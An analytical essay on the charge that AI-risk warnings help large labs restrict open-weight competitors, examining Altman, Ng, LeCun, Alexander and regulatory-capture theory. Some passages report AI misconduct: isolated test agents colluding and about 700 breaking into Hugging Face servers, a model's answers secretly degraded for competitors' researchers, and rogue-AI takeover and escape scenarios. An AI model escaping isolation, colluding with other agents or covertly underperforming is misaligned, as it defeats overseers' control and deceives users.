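# The charge that AI risk arguments protect large firms from open-source competition

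## The dispute of 2023 and the claims it contains

Since 2023, prominent figures in AI have accused the field's largest companies of using fear to protect their business. They say that companies such as OpenAI and Google warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, that these warnings push governments towards strict rules, and that such rules favour large firms by holding back developers who give their models away. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument, as did the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng and several venture capitalists. A signed statement from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, argued that openness makes AI safer. However, many scientists with no stake in the accused companies share the fear, so the charge is hard to settle by showing who profits.

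### Open and closed models

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A *closed model* stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through the developer's service. Fortune (2023) reported that the big technology companies gave both competition and safety as reasons for keeping their models closed.

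*Open-source AI* is a stricter term than *open-weight AI*. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, later wrote one for AI. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. No such standard existed in 2023. O'Brien (2023) noted in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* that computer scientists disagreed about what the term meant. Most people in the dispute said "open source" when they meant open-weight models.

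The difference matters for safety because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The developer of a closed model can block a user or repair a fault. Once the weights are public, users can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. President Biden's 2023 executive order listed the removal of safeguards as a security risk of open weights, but also credited open weights with "substantial benefits to innovation". The question of open release is more pressing for *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time. In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary*, a paper on release policy, still found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

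### Moats and regulatory capture

Investors call a lasting advantage over competitors a *moat*. The metaphor is Warren Buffett's. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, gives the usual examples: size that lowers costs, patents, a high price of entry, and a familiar brand.

A government rule can have the same effect. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", meaning the industry's. He thought established firms would usually rather have barriers to entry than cash subsidies, since a subsidy attracts new rivals who then share it. He gave the example of Texas and Louisiana, which in the early 1930s let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station,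 but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railway. Comparing states across the country, Stigler found lower weight limits where trucks were more serious rivals to trains and where roads were worse, so both the railways' interest in limiting competition and the public's interest in protecting roads had shaped the limits.

Economists now call this *regulatory capture*: the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Stigler never used the phrase in the 1971 article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, and he allowed that regulation may also be "thrust upon" an industry. Later economists have narrowed the thesis. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*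 (2022), Sam Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve safety and still favour large firms. Drug companies, for example, must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large companies can bear the cost far more easily than small ones.

### The Google memo

On 4 May 2023, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published an internal Google document in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. An anonymous person had shared the document on a public chat server. Daniel identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer. Sernau argued that Google and OpenAI had been watching each other while open-source developers overtook them both.

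His evidence came from a few weeks. In late February Meta had released the code for a language model called LLaMA but not the weights, which someone leaked within about a week. Outside developers soon had the model running on a laptop, and they adapted it by training a small add-on instead of the whole network, often for around $100. A group of universities built a chatbot called Vicuna for $300 by training it on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Training one model on the outputs of another is called *distillation*. In a comparison between ChatGPT and Koala, a model from Berkeley, users preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

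Critics quickly made the memo a standard part of their case, but it is weaker evidence than they tend to assume. It was one employee's opinion. Patel and Ahmad wrote that they disagreed with it, and Sernau himself called the method behind Vicuna's scores suspect. He proposed that Google work with open developers and publish the weights of some small models, and he did not suggest asking any government for rules. The memo shows that someone inside Google saw open models as a commercial threat, which establishes a possible motive but is not evidence that Google acted on it.

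### Altman's licensing proposal

Twelve days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). In his opening statement Altman suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman described a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass set tests before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results.

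He was vaguer about where the threshold should be. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest measure would be the amount of computing that goes into a model, and that regulators would adjust the figure as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, and offered two examples off the cuff: manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs, and helping to create novel biological agents. His answers were not entirely consistent. He agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the tools OpenAI was creating should need a licence, then told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was not meant for what models could do at the time.

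Altman told Ossoff that a new law should not stop the work of smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers operating at a smaller scale. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman named a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure "should be on us" and on Google. But he said of smaller companies, "We still need them to comply with things", because a smaller model could also do great harm.

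The following week Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever put the exemption in writing. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit the most powerful AI efforts. Companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" would need no licences or audits. DP Tribune's *Should AI Development Require a License* quotes a later clarification from Altman: "Regulatory capture is bad, and we shouldn't mess with models below the threshold."

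Altman's proposal exempted weaker open models, so the common retelling, in which he asked Congress to license open-source AI, is wrong as it stands. A better complaint is that an open model that reached the threshold would need a licence like any other, and a licence that an agency can revoke is poorly suited to weights that nobody can take back. The effect on open models therefore depended on where the threshold was set and whether it moved, and Altman left both to the legislators.

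Speakers at the hearing itself raised the concern that regulation could favour established companies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and supported a new agency, warned of rules so heavy "that only the big players can do it", and Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they watch. In *The thing about AI I am worried about*, the economist Joshua Gans called a licence "about as classic a restriction on entry as you can get". Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the US Should Create AI Licenses* that leading companies could use such rules to slow competitors who lacked the money and lawyers to comply. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* linked the testimony to the Google memo and described Altman as asking Congress for a moat that the technology did not provide.

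### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of three leading laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. The release also lists many academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

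The sentence proposes no policy and does not mention licences or open models. But company heads and professors both backed its warning two weeks after one of the company heads had asked for licensing, and critics linked the two events.

### Six claims inside the charge

People who make the charge usually make several claims at once, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

The *risk claim* is that the dangers are exaggerated or unfounded. For open models, the useful measure is *marginal risk*, the danger a released model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. Experiments would support the claim if people with a model did no better at a dangerous task than people with a search engine. A clear advantage for those with the model would count against it, as would real attacks that depended on a model, or systems that escaped their developers' control.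 Extinction is harder to test. The fact that it has not happened is very little evidence about the risk, and a long list of signatures mainly shows that many experts are worried.

The *motive claim* is that companies voice these dangers for commercial gain and do not believe them. Internal messages that planned a safety campaign as a way to stop competitors would strongly support it. Warnings that began only when a company had a product to defend would support it less. Early warnings, costly decisions that follow from the stated fear, and the same fear in people with nothing to sell would count against it. Much of the evidence offered is weak. Marcus told the senators that Altman's sincerity was apparent to anyone sitting beside him, and Altman said that he held no equity in OpenAI, which is relevant to his personal gain but not to the company's. Motives can also be mixed. *Bill Gurley rails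 against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Sutskever as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for OpenAI's decision to stop releasing its models openly. In the same interview, Sutskever said that such models would one day make it easy to cause a great deal of harm.

The *lobbying claim* is that large firms press governments for rules that restrict open models or smaller rivals. Public records can settle much of it, especially letters on particular bills, proposed amendments and lobbying disclosures. If a large firm asks for a ban on open weights, that confirms the claim for that firm. If it fights safety bills or asks legislators to exempt small developers, that is evidence against the claim. Speeches are a poor guide because positions change. In May 2025 Altman warned senators against regulation that would slow American AI down, as Fortune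 (2025) reported.

The *exclusion claim* is that such rules would burden small and open developers more than large ones. Its truth does not depend on anyone's intentions. One can test it by reading a rule, identifying which developers fall above its threshold, and comparing the cost of compliance with each developer's budget. The claim gains support if small developers quit or stop releasing weights after a law takes effect and credibly attribute this to the law. A rule that reaches only the richest companies weakens it. Politics does not always favour large firms. Stigler found that under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent.

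The *openness claim* is that open release makes AI safer than closed control does. Supporters need cases in which outsiders found and fixed a flaw because they had the weights, or safety research that no closed service would have permitted. Opponents need cases in which someone used a modified open model to cause harm that a closed developer would have prevented. Both sides have to compare open models with closed ones. A list of accidents with open models is not enough, because closed models also leak and misbehave.

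The last claim is the *concentration forecast* that a few companies will control AI if governments restrict open models. A decline in the number of competitors after a restriction would support the forecast, while continued competition would weaken it. However, Altman told Senator Cory Booker that few companies would be able to train true frontier models "just because of the resources required". If he is right, a few companies could control the market whether or not governments restrict open models.

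Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A chief executive may sincerely fear extinction and still propose a rule that ruins smaller rivals, and another may repeat a true warning for cynical reasons.

### A speaker's interest and the truth of a claim

Stigler observed that butter producers wish to suppress margarine. Suppose a butter producer announces that a competitor's margarine contains poison. The producer would profit if people believed this, so nobody should take the claim on trust, and a laboratory should test the margarine. The producer's motive doesn't affect whether the margarine contains poison. The margarine maker has just as much money at stake, so its claim that the product is safe needs the same test.

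Both sides of the AI dispute have commercial interests. O'Brien reported that IBM's head of government affairs accused the closed camp of "a classic regulatory capture approach" at the launch of the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta had formed to promote open development. Mollman noted that venture capitalists who warn about capture may gain if the start-ups they fund can challenge the leaders. LeCun worked for Meta, and Sernau wrote in his memo that the company was the "one clear winner" of the leak, because developers around the world were improving its model for free and it could put their work directly into its own products.

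## Andrew Ng on extinction fears and the question of motive

Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and the online education company Coursera. He also taught Altman at Stanford. In late October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said this fear had been "a weapon for lobbyists" who wanted laws that would badly damage the open-source community.

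Ng accused companies of producing the fear and lobbyists of using it. The second accusation could be true even if everyone who first voiced the fear meant it. He named no one, as Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) pointed out. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes more of the interview, in which Ng called the extinction story and burdensome licensing two bad ideas that together made the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI. He also said he supported "thoughtful regulation".

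### The word "lying"

The press coverage was harsher than Ng's own words. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) uses "inflating fears" in its headline but "lying about some AI risks" in the first line of its summary, and its web address still contains the word "lying". Neither Business Insider nor SiliconANGLE quotes Ng using that word, but VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* put it in quotation marks when summarising the interview.

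The claim that Ng called the whole field liars comes from a headline. Ng did not immediately answer Business Insider's request for comment. LeCun addressed the word, writing that "lying is a big word that I haven't used" and that some technology leaders were genuinely worried. That same week, Ng wrote in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that he did not doubt that many people with such worries were sincere. The piece appeared in the Halloween issue of The Batch, the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI.

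### Ng's case in his own writing

Ng made the argument more fully in his Halloween letter. He had sought out people who feared extinction and found their scenarios vague. He listed those who gain from spreading fear: individuals who earn speaking fees, non-profits that raise money to fight "phantoms", and legislators who attract donations by acting tough on technology companies. He also accused some lobbyists for large companies of trying to persuade governments to require licences for large models. As an example of harm, he described school students who had become apprehensive about AI after hearing that it might end humanity. They were taking courses designed by Kira Learning, a portfolio company of AI Fund, which Ng runs. He therefore has a stake of his own, since start-ups can build on free models without paying the companies he was accusing.

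Ng repeated the charge that December in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he submitted to a Senate forum. He described "some people" as sincerely worried, where he had written "many" in the letter. Large companies, he wrote, had an interest in exaggerating fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, such as licences or burdensome reporting duties. He cited no internal message, meeting or named lobbyist in either text. He showed that companies had an incentive, which is a reason to look for evidence of a campaign but does not prove there was one.

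Ng wanted governments to regulate applications of AI, such as medical devices, but not the underlying technology. He compared limits on large models to limits on powerful electric motors. He also wanted stricter transparency rules for services with more users, because a company with 100 million users can do more harm and can better afford to comply. This would spare small firms the stricter rules, but it would be hard to apply to open-weight models because a developer who publishes weights cannot count the people who run copies.

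The same statement contains a figure that journalists still repeat. Ng imagined a takeover in three steps and gave each a probability: a leading AI system goes rogue (less than 1 in 1,000), other leading systems fail to expose or stop it (less than 1 in 100), and it gains the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100). Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million over a century. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) presents this as Ng's estimate of the odds. Ng called the calculation a hypothetical illustration of the method, though he added that he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

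The second step is the weak point because, if leading systems resemble one another, whatever makes one go rogue may affect the others, and they may help it. Ng's own newsletter, The Batch, later reported something similar. According to its *Halloween 2026* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a test in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. That is very far from extinction, but it makes the 1 in 100 figure look overconfident.

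### Ng's statements up to 2026

Ng has maintained the accusation for three years, while conceding more about particular dangers. In early 2024 he wrote in The Batch's *AI Jobs Proliferate, Big Compute Giveaway, Generated Video Upgrade* that large businesses and individuals had told governments that AI was impossible to control. In spring 2026, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he said he respected the "intellectual honesty" of people who sincerely feared extinction, but accused big AI companies of calling AI dangerous to block open-source competitors. The same letter described a British study of messages designed to alarm the public, which found that extinction warnings largely failed. If so, extinction was a poor theme for a public campaign, though lobbyists only have to persuade legislators.

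Around June, Ng made a larger concession. Anthropic's model Mythos had become very good at finding flaws in software, and the White House had issued an executive order in response. In The Batch's *Qwen3.7 Max Challenges Google for Third Place, AI Saves Whales*, he wrote that earlier lobbying had relied on science fiction, but that "this time round, there is actually a legitimate risk". In 2023 he had told the Senate that making flaws easier to find favours defenders. He still expected this to be true in the long run, but now worried about the period before defenders caught up. He called the order a reasonable compromise.

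That month he also gave his most specific example. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng accepted its limits on hacking and biological weapons but objected that Anthropic also restricted using Fable to build competing language models. At first the company secretly weakened the model's answers to people doing such research. After protests it agreed to tell users when it did so, but it kept the restriction. Ng concluded that Anthropic had used "safety" arguments "to hinder potential competitors".

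Anthropic's restriction is better evidence than anything Ng offered in 2023, because it is a named company's policy that anyone can examine. It held competitors back, whatever Anthropic intended. But a company that sincerely believed Anthropic's stated reason, that it was unsafe for others to advance AI in this way, would adopt the same policy. The case also involves no lobbying, since a company can set the terms of its own service without a new law.

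In September 2026 Ng told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry was stoking fear for publicity and influence over regulation, as it had done before. The wave of warnings he was referring to began on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. His post reached 150 million views. Constantin reported that The Next Web had investigated the posts that followed and found imitation but no coordination. Coxon is also unlikely to have been seeking publicity for Anthropic, since he gave up his job there to attack it.

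### Warnings from before the companies

By October 2026, company heads were proposing to slow frontier development jointly, and sceptics suspected a trick. That month the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published a long reply to the motive claim. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes several versions of the suspicion, including that companies are advertising the power of their products, that they want to distract people from present harms, and, most popularly, that they want governments to trust only a few large firms. Alexander calls all of these "clearly false", arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

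His best evidence concerns Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. In October 2013 Amodei joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a debate about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. The record is 62 pages long. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology, so nobody could have staged the conversation to protect a product that came a decade later.

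Amodei was working at OpenAI by July 2017, so an interview he gave that month to the podcast 80,000 Hours is weaker evidence. He said he worked mainly on safety, in a team that then consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and he hoped to get them to cooperate. He was still proposing coordination between companies in 2026. Because he had raised the idea nine years earlier, it is hard to argue that he devised it to suit Anthropic's position in 2026.

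Alexander also quotes a New Yorker account of events inside OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to executives that a coalition of laboratories might prevent a catastrophic arms race. Hedley remembers Greg Brockman repeatedly asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Brockman apparently did not see a safety coalition as a way to beat competitors, which fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI talked about safety for that purpose. However, this is one man's memory of a meeting. It also suggests that at least one founder judged safety proposals by their competitive value and might have welcomed one that gave OpenAI an advantage.

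Altman's early record is more ambiguous than Amodei's. In a blog post of February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI's launch, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was then president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and had no AI laboratory to defend. But he was soon helping to found one, and a warning about a great danger was also an argument for a new organisation to deal with it. That June, while helping to set up OpenAI, he said, perhaps half joking, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime.

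### People with nothing to sell

If companies had manufactured the fear, it should be weaker among people they do not pay. Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Alexander describes most of them as academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of human power. Seventy-two percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

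The survey question combines extinction with permanent loss of control, so it does not measure fear of extinction alone. Researchers who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it, which would raise the result. Ng raised another objection to such polls in his Senate statement. Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he argued that people asked about a vivid and very unlikely disaster, even AI scientists, tend to overestimate its likelihood.

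Ng's objection may be sound as an argument about the size of the risk, but it doesn't support the claim about motive, because a researcher who overestimates a danger is mistaken rather than cynical. His list of incentives doesn't explain the survey answers either, since a professor earns no speaking fees and raises no donations by filling in a questionnaire. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers outside the companies share the fear, even if the true share of worried researchers is well below half.

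Geoffrey Hinton replied on X that Ng was calling the idea that AI could cause extinction a conspiracy of big technology companies, and he cited his own resignation as evidence against this: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." He had given much the same reason six months earlier, before he had any accusation to answer. Reuters' *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'* (2023) quotes him as wanting to speak "without considering how this impacts Google". The New Yorker's *Geoffrey Hinton* adds that he no longer had a financial stake in AI's success and that he called himself a latecomer to the worry.

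Hinton's reply refutes the idea that only companies with something to protect spread the fear of extinction, but it does not settle whether others use his fear for their own ends. LeCun told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open models. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, similarly called the belief in extinction a "quasi-religious ideology" that large companies were exploiting to promote their products. LeCun and Whittaker could both be right about the companies even if Hinton was honest.

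Some former employees risked or gave up money because of their views. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Christiano left in 2021 to start a non-profit that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Alexander thinks that Coxon, too, probably gave up millions. People rarely give up that much money over a fear they do not have. However, these cases are weak evidence about the motives of the executives who stayed. Coxon left because he thought Anthropic was being reckless, which raises the question of how its leaders can share his fear and continue.

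### Sincere belief and convenient rules

Alexander has shown that Amodei did not invent his fear to sell a product, and that Altman very probably did not either. But this evidence does not support his conclusion that every version of the corporate story is false. A belief formed honestly in 2013 can become useful to the believer's company in 2026, and he may then repeat it more often or choose the remedies that burden his company least.

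An executive who sincerely believes that advanced AI could kill everyone, and that his own company is the most careful developer, will naturally support rules that stop less careful companies but not his own. LeCun suspected some technology leaders of this attitude, and wrote that in their view "It's okay if *they* do it, but not okay if the populace does it". The belief that careful people should build dangerous AI before careless people do may be correct, but it is open to the same suspicion because it permits the person who holds it to keep running an AI company.

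Amodei answers that his proposals run against his company's interest. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". He thought it too simple to say either that all regulation leads to capture or that it always restrains corporate power, because the effect depends on what a rule contains. He is right about that, and the bills Anthropic supported are better evidence than his word of whether its proposals run against its interest.

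Other sceptics accept that the warnings are sincere but still reject them. After Coxon's resignation, Karpf (2026) wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the warnings were more than marketing and that the people giving them believed what they said. He did not think this gave anyone else a reason to believe them, because nearly the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, a movement that formed partly around Yudkowsky's writing. If Karpf is right, Amodei, Christiano and others who warn of extinction are not independent witnesses, since they may have taken the idea from the same small group. This is an objection to the risk claim, and it explains the warnings as a shared mistake rather than a commercial tactic. It applies less well to 1,580 conference authors or to Hinton, who came to his view late.

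Ng's first accusation, that companies created the fear of extinction, is therefore historically wrong. People were debating extinction before the accused companies existed, and many researchers who gain nothing from the fear share it now. His second accusation, that lobbyists use the fear against open source, can be tested only against the lobbying record. Alexander's first two arguments don't refute it, because companies act through lawyers and lobbyists as well as through founders with long-held convictions.

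### Whether the warnings pay

Most leaders of the largest tech companies discouraged talk of extinction, which they should have encouraged if it protected large companies. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that could match people at most tasks. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies buy, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Exceptions included Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott, who signed the extinction statement, and Elon Musk. But Ng's charge against "large tech companies" fits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind much better than the industry's giants.

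The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. So at least one very large company expected fear of AI to bring it unwelcome regulation, and tried to calm that fear.

Altman became more optimistic as his company grew. In November 2023, six months after he had asked senators for a licensing agency, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His essay *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, does not mention extinction, and the only drawback it specifies is disruption to jobs. Amodei published a long essay on the benefits of AI the following month, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer", though he had never claimed that disaster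 was certain.

These changes came while governments were considering binding rules, and OpenAI opposed California's safety bill in 2024. An executive who used fear to win protective regulation would have raised the alarm at that point, so the timing counts against the simple version of the capture charge. But it does little to restore confidence in Altman's candour, because his emphasis shifted in the direction that suited a company now facing regulation, as one would expect if commercial pressure affected what he said. He may instead have changed his mind when ChatGPT mostly did as users asked. His public statements are not enough to establish which explanation is right, but private messages from the period might be.

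By 2026 both companies were issuing dire warnings again, and the suspicion that they were using fear to sell their products had returned. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that extinction warnings can advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Altman had made a similar point about Anthropic. Ng quotes him as calling it "clearly incredible marketing" to announce that one has built a bomb and then offer customers a shelter for $100 million. Altman was talking about a competitor, though, and he had signed the extinction statement himself.

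Later events support Alexander's point that such a plot would be foolish. According to Ng, the US government restricted exports of Mythos and Fable in June 2026 and required a licence for any foreign national who used them, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable for every user. Ng thought the restrictions were unjustified, but he observed that when a company markets its product through fear, the government is more likely to believe it. This does not prove that Anthropic had no commercial motive, since a plan can backfire, but it does show how badly the supposed strategy can serve a company. Ng expected other countries to invest more in open-source alternatives after seeing how suddenly they could lose access.

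## Yann LeCun on exaggerated dangers

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and he is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. He went further than Ng by naming the executives he accused and explaining in technical terms why he did not expect the catastrophe they feared. Some of his examples are specific enough to check, which makes them a fair test of the risk claim.

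### The accusation of October 2023

In October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted a conference on AI safety at Bletchley Park, LeCun, then still at Meta, told the Financial Times that the companies asking for rules "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". He blamed a "superiority complex", meaning their conviction that nobody else could develop AI safely. He also predicted that premature regulation would strengthen the big technology companies. Readers can check that prediction against the laws that followed, but no record could confirm or refute his insult about a superiority complex.

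On 29 October, after the physicist Max Tegmark challenged him on X to offer arguments, LeCun answered with a long post, which a forum thread called *Regulate Us!* preserves. He wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and trying to capture the regulation of the industry. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* mistakenly lists Ilya Sutskever instead of Amodei. The post names Amodei, as does the CNBC report reprinted in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*.

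LeCun told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people lobbying for a ban on open research. He said that if their "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI, and with it "people's entire digital diet". "Fear-mongering" is a term of abuse, but documents could show whether the lobbying took place, and LeCun cited none.

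He also wrote that "very few" of his academic colleagues believed in the doomsday scenarios. The AI Impacts survey makes that claim hard to defend, even allowing for bias in who chose to answer.

LeCun accepted some regulation. In a post of 1 November reproduced by DailyAI, he called rules for finished products "fine", and necessary for things like driver assistance. He objected to rules on research and development, especially "arbitrary limits on computation levels". Here he disagreed directly with Altman, who had told senators that the amount of computing was the easiest threshold for a licence. In a post the day before, also reproduced by DailyAI, LeCun wrote that at least one big technology company was "not lying about AI existential risk". He meant Meta, and the phrase clearly implies that others were lying, although he said elsewhere that he had not used the word.

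Hassabis replied two days after the long post, telling CNBC that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture and that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had written. He described three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by "bad actors", and the longer-term problem of keeping very capable systems under control. He wanted governments to start on the third early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

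Hassabis's denial is weak evidence because he was himself accused, and particularly because DeepMind was then advising the British government on its approach to AI. Part of his answer even supports LeCun's worry. He called misuse a question of "proliferation" and of access to the systems, and anyone who takes that seriously will probably want some limit on publishing the weights of powerful models. Whatever his motive, his concern about access could lead to rules that restrict open developers.

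### Why LeCun doubts a catastrophe

LeCun thinks people wrongly assume that an intelligent machine would want to rule. If intelligence produced that desire, he told the Financial Times, Einstein would have been rich and powerful. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years at Meta, he gave the example of orangutans, which are clever but do not live in social groups and so have no desire to dominate anyone. He argued that humans have this desire because, unlike machines, they evolved in hierarchies.

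This is a good answer to the scenario in *The Terminator*, but many worried researchers argue that a system could become dangerous without any desire for power. Access to more computers, more resources and staying in operation would help it achieve almost any difficult goal, so it would have reasons to pursue them.

He also considered the models of 2023 far too weak to threaten anyone. He said they were "not capable of planning" or of "real reasoning", and that no car could teach itself to drive in about 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can. He thought the debate about extinction was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He compared regulating the leading models at that point to regulating jet airliners in 1925.

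By 2026 he had narrowed this claim. In a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun still said that language models mainly store knowledge and repeat it, but he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is correct. That exception extends to much of hacking, because breaking into a computer is largely a coding problem and an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked.

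LeCun expects progress to be slow enough for people to correct their mistakes. In April 2023 he wrote that people panicked only because they believed in a "hard take-off", in which humanity is doomed the minute someone switches on a superintelligent machine. Two months later Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that AI would always run in a data centre "with an off switch", and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". His argument assumes that developers will recognise the danger in time and that all of them will stop, even those who fear a competitor won't.

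LeCun told TIME that engineers would make AI safe as they had made airliners safe, through decades of careful refinement. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during that trial and error. The comparison works for accidents that leave survivors to learn from them, so it offers little comfort about extinction.

LeCun does not think guardrails can be reliable on a language model, which generates text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. In 2022 he proposed a different design for more advanced systems. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* lists its six modules as configurator, perception, world model, cost, actor and short-term memory. Roughly, the perception module works out the current situation, the actor proposes actions, the world model predicts their results, and the cost module scores those results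 against the system's objectives. The system then chooses the plan with the best score.

Engineers would include guardrails among the system's objectives. LeCun told TIME that such a system "by construction" could not produce an output that broke the guardrails, and that designing them would be like writing laws for people.

LeCun's proposed design has the advantage of making a system's aims more explicit than they are in a language model. But the system's safety would depend on its guardrails and its predictions. If the world model wrongly predicted that a plan was harmless, the plan would pass the guardrails, and a capable planner might find harmful plans that the rules don't forbid. Open release would make the system harder to keep safe, because anyone who downloaded it could rewrite its objectives.

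The leading companies were building language models rather than the kind of system LeCun proposed. In his October 2023 post, he wrote that current language models "are not driven by objectives" and warned against extrapolating from their weaknesses. The safety he claims for his design therefore does not extend to these models.

In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun gave a separate reason for confidence in language models, saying that developers could fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers (reported in 박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). This safeguard helps only as long as the developer controls the model, so it is weakest for the open-weight models LeCun most wants to protect.

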